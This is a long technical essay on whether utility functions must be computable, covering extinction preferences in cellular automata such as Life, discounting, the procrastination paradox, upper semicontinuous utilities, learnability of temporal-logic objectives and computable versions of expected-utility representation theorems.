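| Every live cell in Life is gone | There is a time... | Σ1 |
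| The universe stops changing | There is a time... | Σ1 |
| At some step there are no organisms | There is a time... | Σ1 |
| Organisms disappear for good | There is a time such that for all later times... | Σ2 |
| Organisms keep reappearing forever | For all times there is a later time... | Π2 |
| An infinite starting pattern in Life dies out | There is a time such that for all cells... | Σ2 |
| No finite pattern survives under a given rule | For all patterns there is a time... | Π2 |
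| Each cell is eventually dead for good | For all cells there is a time such that for all later times... | Π3 |

The last row is about individual cells rather than the whole universe. A lone glider crosses each cell on its path and never comes back, so every cell is eventually dead for good even though the glider survives forever.

The levels in the table are upper limits. Particular automata may be easier, but some are as hard as their level allows. For example, we can extend the automaton that simulates a Turing machine with a state that the detector recognises as an organism. The cell with the head enters this state for one step whenever the machine prints a digit. Organisms then keep reappearing if and only if the machine prints infinitely many digits, and deciding whether it does is as hard as any Π2 question.

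These preferences therefore fail even the weaker requirement of limit computability. An agent who cares about live cells can guess "survives" and change her guess once, if the grid becomes empty. An agent who cares whether organisms disappear for good might guess "extinct" whenever there are none and "not extinct" whenever they return, but her guesses never settle if organisms keep returning. No other method of guessing works for every universe. If one did, we could ask a halting oracle whether the guess would ever change after step 1, then after step 2, and so on, until the oracle answered "no". The guess at that step would be right, so a halting oracle would be enough to decide whether organisms disappear for good. This is impossible because that question is strictly harder than the halting problem.

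Sometimes, though, the guesses must settle because of how the universe works. In *Algorithmic Irreducibility in a Cellular Automata Universe*, Gregory Chaitin describes a two-dimensional automaton that calculates better and better approximations to Chaitin's constant, Ω, which is the probability that a program written by fair coin flips halts. No algorithm can compute Ω, but each digit of the approximations fluctuates for a while and then settles on its correct value. If an agent counts a 1 in a particular place as life, she can guess the current digit and be wrong only finitely often, though in general she won't know when her guesses have become permanently correct.

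An infinite starting pattern is harder because a program cannot inspect the whole grid even once. If widely spaced copies of the seven-cell pattern that vanishes after 130 steps fill the plane, all life is gone by then, but a program that has searched only a finite region can't rule out a two-by-two block somewhere beyond it. Finding live cells doesn't settle the question either, since they may die later. A question about all possible patterns in two dimensions can be undecidable even if it concerns only a single step. Wolfram cites a result by Jarkko Kari from the late 1980s that no algorithm can always tell whether a two-dimensional rule is reversible.

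### Recognising an organism

So far, the agent has been given a detector. A detector for gliders is easy to write, since a glider has only a few shapes and a program can search for them all. But an automaton's rule is defined only over cells and doesn't specify which patterns are organisms. Two people can therefore agree on every cell in a history, use computable detectors, and still have a disagreement about whether life has died out that more computation won't resolve.

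Caspar Oesterheld's work shows how hard it is to avoid choosing a detector by hand. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wants to state precisely the ethical view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. He uses cellular automata because they come with no list of agents. Any finite set of cells, together with their states, is a "structure" and might have preferences. To estimate how likely it is that a structure s has a utility function u as its goal, he uses Bayes' theorem:

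P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to create s. P(u) is higher for simpler goals. The welfare of s in a history h is then the sum of P(u | s) · u(h) over all possible utility functions u, and the quantity to be maximised is the summed welfare of every structure at every step. Oesterheld suggests that a meaningless clump of cells will have a constant utility function, which gives all histories the same value and so does not affect any choice.

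This removes the need for a sharp line between organisms and everything else, but an agent with an extinction preference still needs one to know when the last organism is gone. She could choose a cut-off for how strongly a structure must have goals to count as an organism. No general algorithm would be able to apply that cut-off, because Oesterheld's formula is uncomputable, as he acknowledges. It sums over all utility functions, and for P(u) he suggests the Solomonoff prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs.

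Oesterheld notes that that prior gives every uncomputable utility function a probability of zero. A utility function that depends only on whether a history ever becomes lifeless is uncomputable, so under the prior no structure, however sophisticated, could count as having it.

More ordinary definitions of an organism can also raise the level of the question. Suppose an organism is anything that would eventually copy itself if left alone on an empty grid. A simulation can confirm that a structure does this, but may never confirm that it doesn't. The claim that there is a step without organisms is then Σ2 rather than Σ1, because it means that there is a step at which, for every structure and however long we wait, no copy appears.

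### Patterns that can't come back

For some definitions of life, the question is easier than it appears from the table. Salo and Törmä remark that, after decades of study, mathematicians had proved almost nothing about the limits of Life's eventual behaviour. Salo and Törmä made progress by running Life backwards, from a pattern to its predecessors, which are the patterns that turn into it in a single step. Some patterns have many predecessors and others have none.

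Computer searches found a patch of cells that, wherever it appears, was already there one step earlier. The patch is a 22-by-28 rectangle with eight cells missing at each corner. It can last forever, because it fits inside a finite pattern that never changes. A glider can destroy it, and after that nothing can rebuild it in the same place.

Suppose an agent counts only this patch as life. A finite starting pattern contains finitely many copies of it, and their number can never rise, so if none are left at some step, none will ever appear again. Whether this kind of life disappears for good is therefore a Σ1 question rather than a Σ2 one.

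Salo and Törmä also proved that, for every n, some pattern can appear after n steps but cannot appear after n + 1 or more steps from any starting state. R. Banks had settled the case n = 0 in 1971, and the following year Conway offered $50 for a solution to the case n = 1. It stayed open until 2016, when a member of an online forum proved the cases from 1 to 3. If an agent cares only whether such a pattern is permanently gone, she can answer "yes" for every step after the nth without any simulation.

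They also studied which finite patterns can appear arbitrarily late. Deciding whether a given pattern can do so is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows whether the problem is undecidable, as it is for some one-dimensional automata. The pattern's surroundings can be anything, whereas earlier constructions of computers in Life needed the rest of the plane to be empty or at least not to interfere.

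Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, answered a question Salo and Törmä had left open. They found a finite pattern that can appear arbitrarily late, as can its 90-degree rotation, but the two can never appear in the same universe, however far apart they are. If the first pattern is present, it was also present two steps earlier, and the further back we look, the longer the vertical strip of fixed, repeating cells that must run through it. The rotated pattern requires a horizontal strip in the same way. Far enough back, the two strips cross and require different states for the same cell. The proof relies partly on computer checks.

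An agent who wants both patterns to last forever in one universe therefore wants something impossible. It also follows that neither can last forever if the universe starts with finitely many live cells. The strips contain live cells at regular intervals, so a copy that survives longer needs more live cells at the start.

### Discounting the future

As with halting, an agent can make an extinction preference computable by caring less about later events. Suppose that extinction at step T lowers utility by 0.99ᵀ, and that survival forever doesn't lower it at all. A program can then compute the loss to within 0.01 by simulating 459 steps. If life has died out by then, the program can calculate the loss from T. If it hasn't, the loss is less than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.0099, so the program can print 0 and stop.

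Wolfram's first pattern dies out after 36 steps, which lowers the agent's utility by about 0.70, while the death of his second lowers it by about 0.00004. If she needs a precision of only 0.01, she never has to learn whether the second pattern dies out. Running a pattern for 688 steps is enough to determine the loss to within a thousandth, and each further decimal place takes about 229 more steps.

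The same method works for organisms that come and go, provided she has a computable detector for them. Suppose each step t with an organism in it is worth 0.99ᵗ. The steps from 917 onwards are then worth less than 0.01 in total, so she can calculate the value of the whole run to within 0.01 by simulating only the earlier steps. She no longer has to know whether organisms will keep returning forever.

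With an infinite starting pattern, discounting by time isn't enough, because a program can't check the whole grid at even one step. The glider maximizer, an imaginary agent that Vanessa Kosoy described, also has a limit in space. It lives inside Life and counts only the gliders in its forward light cone, which is the part of the universe that it could influence. If N(t) is the number of gliders there at step t, its utility is

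U = N(0) + β·N(1) + β²·N(2) + ...,

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. If the cone starts from one cell, it has (2t + 1)² cells at step t. The possible number of gliders grows no faster than this, and the powers of β shrink quickly enough to keep the sum finite. With β = 0.99, simulating 3,000 steps is enough to fix U to within 0.01. Without the discount, the sum could be infinite.

One reader of Kosoy's proposal didn't want an agent to stop caring after some very large number of steps. Kosoy replied that the glider maximizer cares about every step, just less about later ones. The agent who discounts extinction also cares about every step, since she always prefers a later extinction to an earlier one. But she makes odd trades. Suppose one universe will die out at step 36 and another at step 500, and she can either keep the first going for one more step or make the second last forever.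 The extra step is worth about 0.0070 units to her and the eternal survival about 0.0066, so she chooses the extra step.

A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse that choice, but the same kind of trade would reappear further in the future. With a factor of 0.999999, the remaining loss takes about 4.6 million steps to fall below 0.01, rather than 459. Whatever the factor, a late enough extinction barely lowers her utility, so she no longer cares whether life ever ends, only how soon.

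## Endless histories, continuity and the unpressed button

Discounting makes a preference over endless histories computable because a program can stop reading a history once the remaining steps hardly matter. A program can stop early in this way for every computable utility over histories, but not for a preference about whether something ever happens. Such a preference can also leave an agent without a best course of action.

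### Why a computable utility is continuous

Suppose every history uses the same finite alphabet. A utility U is continuous if, for every history ω and every positive fraction ε, there is a number n such that every history with the same first n symbols as ω has utility within ε of U(ω).

To prove that a computable U is continuous, suppose we run the program that computes it on ω with a precision of ε/2. The program halts after reading finitely many symbols, all among the first n, and prints a fraction q. On any history ω′ with the same first n symbols, it reads the same symbols, goes through the same steps and prints q again. U(ω) and U(ω′) are both within ε/2 of q, so they are within ε of each other.

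Here n may depend on ω, but for a computable utility a single n works for all histories. Suppose instead that, at some precision, some strings of every length were too short for the program to finish. The alphabet is finite, so infinitely many of these strings begin with the same symbol. Infinitely many of those share a second symbol, and so on. Continuing in this way, we get an infinite history whose every initial part is too short. The program would never halt on it, which contradicts the assumption that it computes U.

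So for each precision there is a horizon H, a number of symbols after which the program has always finished. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds H. It tries H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, running the program on every string of length H, and stops at the first H for which no run needs another symbol.

A computable utility over histories is therefore bounded. For a precision of 1, the program can print only finitely many fractions, because there are only finitely many strings of length H. This excludes the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if that takes n flips. The chance of taking n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each n adds 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite.

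A continuous utility can still be uncomputable. Suppose sunshine on day n is worth 1/2ⁿ, as in the earlier example, but only if the nth Turing machine halts. Late days still add very little, so the utility is continuous. But a program that computed this utility could decide whether the nth machine halts by evaluating the history in which the sun shines only on day n.

### The procrastination paradox

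You have a button you can press on any day. You gain 10 units of utility if you ever press it and lose 10 if you never do. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses this example to show how much the computability tenet rules out. We can write your history as a string, with a 0 for each day you wait and a 1 for each day you press.

If you never press the button, your history is 000000... and is worth −10. If you press it after n days, your history starts with the same n symbols but is worth 10. This is true however large n is, so the utility is discontinuous at 000000..., and no program computes it.

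The decision is also odd. You get 10 units whether you press the button on day 1 or day 2, so you lose nothing by waiting a day. The same is true on every later day. But if you never press it, you end up 20 units worse off than if you had pressed it on any day.

With these payoffs, pressing at once is as good as any other policy. It is the only sensible choice if you think there is any chance p that you would otherwise never press, since waiting is then worth only 10 − 20p. The problem is more serious if you have a reason to wait. Suppose that you also gain 1/2ᵗ units for each day t on which you wait before your first press. If you press after T days of waiting, you get

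10 + (1 − 1/2ᵀ) = 11 − 1/2ᵀ.

That is 10.5 units after one day, 10.75 after two and 10.875 after three. Each further day adds something, and the totals approach 11 without reaching it, so no date is best. If you always wait, you get −10 + 1 = −9, so there is no best policy.

The original paradox was about trust between agents rather than one agent's payoffs. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports results from a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in December 2013. One aim of this research was to let an agent build a successor that it trusts, which builds another, and so on. Suppose each agent in an endless line wants someone to press the button. Each one reasons that if it doesn't press, a later agent will, so it leaves the button alone. Nobody presses it, because they all reason the same way.

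The note's main theorem, by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, concerns an infinite series of theories that all include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which means they can be true only of number systems with extra elements larger than every ordinary whole number. Agents who reason with such theories could prove that someone will press the button on some day, although nobody presses it on day 1, day 2 or any other ordinary day.

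The same thing can happen when the agents use probabilities instead of proofs. The post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes agents who consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives consistent probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Agent i presses the button on day i if it thinks there is any chance that nobody will press it later.

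Suppose the oracle gives a probability below 1 that someone presses on day i or later. The probability that someone presses on day i + 1 or later can't be higher, so it is also below 1. Agent i therefore presses, which contradicts the oracle's answer, so the oracle must give a probability of 1 for every i. But then no agent has a reason to press, and the oracle can consistently predict that each agent will wait and that someone will eventually press.

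A deadline would solve the problem, because the agent on the last day would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. Without a last day, each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's and has no other basis.

### Utilities that never drop at a limit

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the glider maximizer, blames the utility function for the paradox. In 2015 she suggested that we should admit only upper semicontinuous utilities. Suppose the histories h₁, h₂, h₃, ... converge to h, meaning that they agree with h on more and more of their initial symbols. The condition is then

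lim sup U(hₙ) ≤ U(h).

The limit superior on the left-hand side is the largest value that the utilities come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The condition therefore allows utility to jump up at a limit but not to drop. The button preference violates it because histories in which you press later and later are all worth 10, but they converge to the history in which you never press, which is worth −10. Every continuous utility and every computable utility satisfies the condition.

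The condition can also be stated in terms of the best outcome still possible. Let Bₙ(ω) be the utility of the best history that has the same first n symbols as ω (or the least upper bound, if there is no best one). As n grows, Bₙ(ω) never rises, and it is never below U(ω). U is upper semicontinuous exactly when Bₙ(ω) converges to U(ω) for every ω. If you never press the button, Bₙ(ω) is 10 every day, because you could still press tomorrow, but U(ω) is −10, so U is not upper semicontinuous.

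If the condition holds, an agent who always keeps open the possibility of getting v units will end up with at least v, even if she never does anything to secure them. Putting something off forever can then do harm only if the prospects get worse along the way. Kosoy claims that the condition resolves the paradox in the precise sense of Yudkowsky's note, but she leaves out the proof.

The condition also guarantees that a best policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations at each step. A policy specifies what the agent does after each finite record of what has happened. We can number these records, so a policy is itself an infinite string over a finite alphabet.

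1. Let s be the least upper bound of the expected utilities that policies can achieve, and take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach s.
2. Infinitely many of these policies prescribe the same action after the first record. Infinitely many of those also agree about the second record, and so on. These shared choices define a policy π, and we can keep a subsequence of policies that agree with π on more and more records. Mathematicians call this property of the space of policies compactness.
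3. For any fixed n, the first n symbols of the history depend on only finitely many of a policy's choices. Late policies in the subsequence make the same choices as π there, so they give those n symbols the same probabilities as π does.
4. Bₙ depends only on the first n symbols, so its expected value is the same under π as under those late policies. Under each of them it is at least their expected utility, because Bₙ is never below U. Their expected utilities approach s, so the expected value of Bₙ under π is at least s.
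5. As n grows, Bₙ approaches U. If utilities are bounded, as Kosoy assumes, the expected value of U under π is therefore also at least s, and π is a best policy.

In the button example, the first four steps still hold. The policy π is to wait forever, and the expected value of Bₙ never falls below s. Only the last step fails, because Bₙ does not approach U.

Kosoy also applies upper semicontinuity to open-ended searches. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to search for a fast algorithm, which she may never find. If not searching is worth 0 and searching forever without success is worth −1, then upper semicontinuity implies that there is a time T after which success is worth less than −0.5. A search that succeeds only after T was not worth starting. So the agent needs to know whether the search will succeed by T, but not whether it will ever succeed. The drawback is that she can't value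 the algorithm equally whenever she finds it.

Demski would rather not restrict preferences in this way. He wants a theory that covers as many coherent preferences as possible, so that it doesn't exclude some that humans have. If there is no best policy, he would aim for a bound on how much the agent loses. Kosoy finds discontinuous utilities strange and poorly motivated.

The lack of a best policy does little harm to an agent who can commit to a date. In the example with a reward for waiting, pressing after ten days gives you all but 1/1024 of the 11 units you could hope for. But it is disastrous for an agent who decides afresh each day and always prefers to wait one more day, because that agent never presses the button.

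### Hoping for extinction and fearing it

Kosoy's condition treats preferences for and against extinction differently. Suppose two agents each have a universe of their own, in which life will last forever unless the agent uses a switch that kills everything. Both agents get 1/2ᵗ units of utility for each step t at which something is alive. One agent, the destroyer, also gains 10 units if life ever ends, while the other, the guardian, loses 10.

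| When the agent uses the switch | Destroyer's total | Guardian's total |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 10.5 | −9.5 |
| After 2 steps | 10.75 | −9.25 |
| After 10 steps | About 10.999 | About −9.001 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

The destroyer is in the same position as someone paid to delay pressing the button. He always does better by waiting one more step, but he does badly if he waits forever. The guardian's totals also rise as she waits, but they jump higher still if she waits forever, so her best policy is never to use the switch.

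Kosoy's condition is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary. It guarantees the guardian one, whatever her options and other continuous preferences, but doesn't guarantee the destroyer one. He would still have a best policy if he didn't enjoy watching, since he could use the switch at once.

Halting preferences show the same asymmetry if we describe a machine's run by an endless record. A reward of 2 units for halting violates the condition, because runs that halt later and later are all worth 2 but converge to a run worth 0. A penalty of 2 units for halting satisfies it.

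Kosoy's third example is a bonus for living forever. Living for T years is worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and living forever is worth 2. If τ is 100 years, a life of 100 years is worth about 0.63 and a life of 1,000 years about 0.99995. The value of a finite life approaches 1 as the life gets longer but never reaches it, so utility jumps by 1 at the limit.

Kosoy's bonus makes a civilisation that eventually dies worse by at least 1 than one that lasts forever, however long the first one survives. An agent who discounts the future gives up this fixed gap. In a discussion of the paradox, one participant thought we might want continuous utilities, but asked whether there is any time t such that a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. If utility is continuous, there must be such a time, however strictly we interpret "almost".

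The guardian's utility and the bonus for living forever are both uncomputable, because an upward jump makes a utility function discontinuous just as a drop does. A best policy may therefore exist even though no algorithm can find it. Suppose the guardian can create one of two universes and wants one in which life survives. One is at least as good as the other, but, as with the choice between two machines, no program can choose correctly in every case.

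If a preference has only two values, satisfied and unsatisfied, it is upper semicontinuous exactly when every failure becomes certain at some finite step. Life's survival meets this test, because its end would make failure certain. Some of the harder preferences from the last section fail the test, and so do their opposites. Suppose an agent wants organisms to keep reappearing forever. If they first appear at step n and then return at every later step, she is satisfied, however large n is. As n grows, these histories converge to one in which no organism ever appears, which does not satisfy her. An agent who wants organisms to disappear for good is satisfied if they do so after step n, but not with the limit as n grows, in which they never disappear. Because both preferences fail the test, neither agent is guaranteed a best policy.

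### Putting the answer in the first symbol

The discontinuity might depend only on how we write histories down. Demski considers a new code in which the first symbol is 1 if you ever press the button and 0 if you never do, followed by the daily record. A program can then compute the utility by reading only the first symbol.

Demski replies that this code allows the string 1000000..., which describes no possible world. Its first symbol means that you press the button at some point, but the rest mean that you never do. He challenges defenders of computability to find a code that makes the utility computable, describes every world and has no invalid strings. He also expects a reductionist to object to the new code, because reductive utility requires a description in terms of basic physical facts, and "you press the button at some point" isn't one of them. He does not claim that this settles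 the matter.

No code over a finite alphabet can meet the challenge if it also lets a program work out what happens on each day. Suppose there is such a code. We can then write a program that takes any string and determines whether you ever press the button in the world the string describes. If you never do, the program prints 0. If you do, it checks each day in order and prints the number of the first day on which you press.

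This program halts on every string, since every string is valid, so it has a horizon H by the argument at the start of this section. There are only finitely many strings of length H, so the program can print only finitely many numbers, the largest of which is some N. The code therefore has no string for worlds in which you first press the button after day N, which contradicts the assumption that it describes every world.

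An infinite alphabet would avoid the contradiction. The first symbol could then be the number of the day you first press the button, or a special symbol for "never". Every string could be valid and the utility would be computable. But infinitely many strings could each begin with a different symbol, so the space of histories would no longer be compact, and the proof that a best policy exists would not apply.

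Changing the code also fails to give the agent who gains by waiting a best policy. The utility becomes continuous, but the options and their values are the same as before. As the time of the press gets later, the strings that describe the agent's history converge to 1000000..., which no policy can produce. That string would be worth 11, the total that the agent can approach but never reach.

### Learning from finitely many trials

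So far, the agents have known how their actions affect the world. In reinforcement learning, agents have to learn this by trial and error. Researchers often give an agent a reward at each step and discount later rewards. Some instead state the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A designer can ask for a pole that always stays up, a car that eventually reaches its destination, or a pendulum that eventually stays up for good. The last goal has the same form as the wish that organisms disappear for good.

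Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which of these objectives an agent can reliably learn to achieve. They required a guarantee that, with high probability, the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of trials. The limit may depend on the objective, the numbers of states and actions, and the required precision and probability of success, but not on how the environment works, since the agent doesn't know that. They proved that such a guarantee is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved the objective. It is therefore possible for "stay up for two steps" but not for "eventually reach the goal".

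Their example has two possible environments. In both, the agent starts in a neutral state and has two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p, and the other leads to a bad state with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action leads to which state. If the agent knew which environment it was in, it could repeat the right action until it reached the good state.

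In N trials, the chance of ever leaving the neutral state is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, this is about one in a thousand after 1,000 trials. An agent that has never left the neutral state can't tell the actions apart. More trials would help if p were known, but for any fixed number of trials there is a p small enough to make them almost useless.

The objective "never reach the bad state" fails in the same two environments. So an agent that has to learn its policy from experience isn't helped by the fact that a best policy always exists for avoiding an event but not always for reaching one.

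Yang and colleagues note that one solution is to assume more about the environment. If the agent knows that p is at least 0.01, it has a better than 99% chance of leaving the neutral state at least once in 459 trials. Another solution is to change the objective, and the later paper by the same three researchers shows which changes are enough. If the objective is continuous, a limited number of trials suffices, and if it is also computable, a limited amount of computation suffices too.

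The proof uses the horizon from the start of this section. The algorithm finds an H such that everything after step H changes the value by at most half the permitted error, then replaces the objective with one that depends only on the first H steps. To do this, it treats each possible record of those steps as a separate state and gives a single reward at the end. Algorithms with the required guarantee already existed for problems of this kind.

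An objective can be learnable without being continuous. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective worth 0 for the single history abaabaaab..., in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 for every other history. This is discontinuous because histories that depart from the pattern very late are still worth 1. But in an environment with finitely many states, an agent that follows a fixed rule without memory has no chance of producing exactly that history, so every such rule is optimal and there is nothing to learn. The researchers knew of no objective like this in earlier work, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, learnable objectives in the literature.

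One objective that meets their condition is a version of temporal logic in which "eventually" can expire. It expires with a fixed probability at each step, and the event has to happen before then. If this probability is 0.01, an event at step T is worth 0.99ᵀ, the same discount that made the extinction preference computable. If it is 0.001, the horizon for a precision of 0.01 grows from 459 steps to about 4,600, and the horizon grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. At zero, "eventually" has its ordinary meaning, and no horizon is long enough.

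## Whether the axioms of expected utility demand a computable utility

The case for maximising expected utility usually rests on a representation theorem, which proves that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, she maximises the expectation of some utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. Their axioms allow uncomputable utilities, so they don't exclude preferences about whether a Turing machine halts or a cellular automaton dies out, though they do imply a computable utility when combined with one further premise.

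### Checking the halting preference

Write P ≺ Q if the agent strictly prefers lottery Q to lottery P, and αP + (1 − α)R for the lottery that gives her P with probability α and R otherwise. There are three axioms:

1. Ordering: of any two lotteries, she finds at least one to be at least as good as the other, and this ranking is transitive.
2. Independence: if P ≺ Q and α is above 0, then αP + (1 − α)R ≺ αQ + (1 − α)R for every lottery R.
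3. Continuity: if P ≺ Q ≺ R, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αP + (1 − α)R ≺ Q ≺ βP + (1 − β)R.

Independence means that adding the same chance of R to both lotteries never reverses a preference. Continuity means that no lottery is infinitely better or worse than another. An agent satisfies all three axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that P ≺ Q exactly when the expected value of u is higher under Q than under P. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives a proof that a computer can check.

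Suppose an agent values a Turing machine at 2 units if it halts and at 0 if it runs forever. Her outcomes are Turing machines, and each lottery gives probabilities to finitely many of them. Let h(P) be the total probability that lottery P gives to machines that halt. The expected utility of P is then 2h(P). She prefers whichever lottery has the higher h.

Ordering holds because h(P) and h(Q) are real numbers, so one is at least as large as the other. Independence holds because h(αP + (1 − α)R) = αh(P) + (1 − α)h(R), which rises if we replace P with a lottery that has a higher h. For continuity, suppose P never yields a halting machine, R always does, and Q does half the time. A lottery with a 90% chance of P and a 10% chance of R has an h of 0.1, so it is worse than Q, whose h is 0.5. Swapping the two chances raises h to 0.9, so that lottery is better than Q. Whenever h(P) < h(Q) < h(R),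 a mixture of P and R is worse than Q if we put enough weight on P, and better if we put enough on R.

This check does not require a method for finding h(P). The ordering axiom requires that one lottery be at least as good as the other, but not that the agent can find out which. Lopez-Wild notes that some critics already consider this axiom unrealistic because it gives an agent preferences over every possible pair of gambles. An agent with the halting preference still satisfies the axiom, but she adds to the critics' case because she may prefer one machine to another without ever being able to discover that she does.

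The extinction preferences, including those harder than the halting problem, satisfy the axioms by the same argument, with h(P) replaced by the probability that the preference is satisfied. The button preference from the last section also satisfies the axioms, although its utility is discontinuous, because the continuity axiom only restricts how preferences respond to small changes in probabilities. It doesn't require histories that agree for a long time to have similar utilities.

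The axioms do exclude an agent who cares so much about halting that money only breaks ties. She prefers a machine that runs forever plus $1 to the same machine alone, but would give up the dollar for any chance of halting. For any α below 1, she ranks a lottery that gives her the machine alone with probability α and a halting machine otherwise above the non-halting machine plus $1, so her preferences violate the continuity axiom. They would violate it in the same way if she cared this much about whether a coin landed heads, so the violation doesn't depend on computability.

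### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities are known. Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from an agent's preferences between acts. His sure-thing principle requires that the agent's preference between two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. If she would rather win a prize when event A happens than when event B happens, she counts as thinking A more probable. Another axiom requires her to make the same choice whatever the prize. A further axiom lets us divide the states into events as improbable as we like, which makes these comparisons fine enough to determine exact probabilities. Together, Savage's axioms yield a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome.

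None of Savage's axioms mentions algorithms either. Lopez-Wild leaves a computable version of the theorem to future work, but has published results on the probability half. *Computable Qualitative Probability* gives an algorithm that computes numerical probabilities from judgements about which events are more likely, but *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) proves that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures. This presumably refers to measures that are only finitely additive, whose probabilities need not add up correctly over infinitely many separate events. Savage's axioms allow such measures, so a computable version of the theorem would probably have to exclude them.

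### Adding computable comparisons

Lopez-Wild's computable version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, published in *Synthese* in 2025, has two motivations. First, humans, animals and existing algorithms can probably do no more than a Turing machine can, so we should ask when an agent counts as maximising a computable utility. Second, a scientist who wants to predict someone's choices needs a way to calculate a utility function from that person's preferences, and the classical theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists. With finitely many outcomes, the scientist can write down an explicit definition, but with infinitely many, the classical theorem gives no general method.

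The theorem covers outcomes that form a computable Polish space, which is a set with a measure of distance and a list of simple points that come arbitrarily close to every point. A program must be able to compute the distance between any two simple points, and the set must contain the limit of every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to one another. The real numbers qualify, with fractions as the simple points. So do endless strings of 0s and 1s, with those that contain only 0s from some point on as the simple points. A gamble is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is simple if it has finitely many possible outcomes, all of them simple points with fractional probabilities.

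Lopez-Wild calls a preference relation "computable continuous" if it meets two conditions. First, a strict preference must still hold after any small enough change to either gamble. Second, there must be a program that, given any simple gamble, lists everything strictly better than it and everything strictly worse. The program doesn't have to recognise ties, so if two gambles are equally good, it may search forever without finding a difference.

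The theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy this premise and the classical axioms, then she maximises the expectation of a computable utility. The proof also shows how to calculate that utility from her preferences. The classical proof fixes a worse gamble at 0 and a better one at 1. As in the earlier example with three outcomes, the utility of any gamble in between is the chance of the better gamble at which she is indifferent between that gamble and a mixture of the fixed two. The classical proof establishes that this number exists but gives no way to compute it. No search can confirm that she is exactly indifferent, whereas Lopez-Wild's proof uses only strict comparisons.

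If missing the wedding has utility 0 and arriving on time has utility 1, then arriving an hour late has utility 0.6 for the traveller. A program can estimate this value without being given it, by comparing arriving late with lotteries that get her there on time with probability 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and otherwise make her miss the wedding. It has to run all the comparisons in parallel, because the one at 0.60 is a tie and never finishes. The comparisons at 0.59 and 0.61 do finish and place the utility between those numbers, so 0.60 is within 0.01 of the true value. A finer set of lotteries gives more precision.

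The scale also extends beyond its two fixed points. To find out whether an outcome x is worth more than 4, the program compares arriving on time with a lottery that gives her x with probability 1/4 and otherwise makes her miss the wedding.

Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If a utility is computable and the outcomes have a computable form of compactness, then the resulting preferences meet all the premises. Compactness is the property used in the last section to prove that a best policy exists. Endless histories over a finite alphabet have the computable form, so preferences over them meet the premises exactly when they can be represented by a computable utility. According to the paper, whether the converse holds without compactness is an open question.

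### Rankings without lotteries

Marcel Richter and Kam-Chau Wong had already studied computable preferences without probabilities in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (1996). They consider a consumer who ranks bundles of goods, where a program can compute the quantity of each good to any precision. Her preference is computable if an algorithm confirms that one bundle is strictly better than another whenever that is true. They prove that every such preference has a computable utility and that every computable utility yields a computable preference. The utility theorem also appears in *Computable preference and utility* (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 1999).

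They too had to avoid ties, because indifference is generally uncomputable even if strict preference is computable. Their algorithm lists the bundles whose quantities are fractions and gives each a fraction between 0 and 1, with higher fractions for better bundles. To evaluate a new bundle, it searches the list for better and worse ones. The better bundles set an upper limit on the new bundle's utility and the worse ones set a lower limit. The upper limit falls and the lower limit rises as the search continues, and the algorithm stops when the two are close enough.

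In this setting, then, every computable preference has a computable utility. The answer may differ under other definitions of a computable preference. Gérard Debreu proved that continuous preferences have a utility function under broad conditions, but Bridges and Richman (1991), in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem*, announce that the theorem fails in the computable setting ("recursive" is an older word for computable). Richter and Wong, in *Computable Demand*, also mention negative results from other approaches to computability.

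Whether the utility must be computable also depends on whether the preference covers lotteries. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the middle one has a utility p whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem. Ranking the three outcomes is trivial, and the numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent that ranking. But those numbers misrank some lotteries, and ranking them all correctly requires p or a rescaled version of it. A program that could confirm every strict preference between lotteries could be used to compute p. So the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can be uncomputable when the ranking of outcomes is computable, but not when the ranking of lotteries is computable in Lopez-Wild's sense.

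### Where the halting preference fails

Let L be a machine that loops forever and N one that halts. The agent strictly prefers any machine that halts to any that doesn't. So for any machine M, she strictly prefers M to L if M halts, and N to M if it doesn't. If her strict preferences were computable, a program could list the machines she prefers to L and the machines she ranks below N, and search both lists until it found M. The list containing M would show whether M halts. No program can decide this for every machine, so her strict preferences are not computable.

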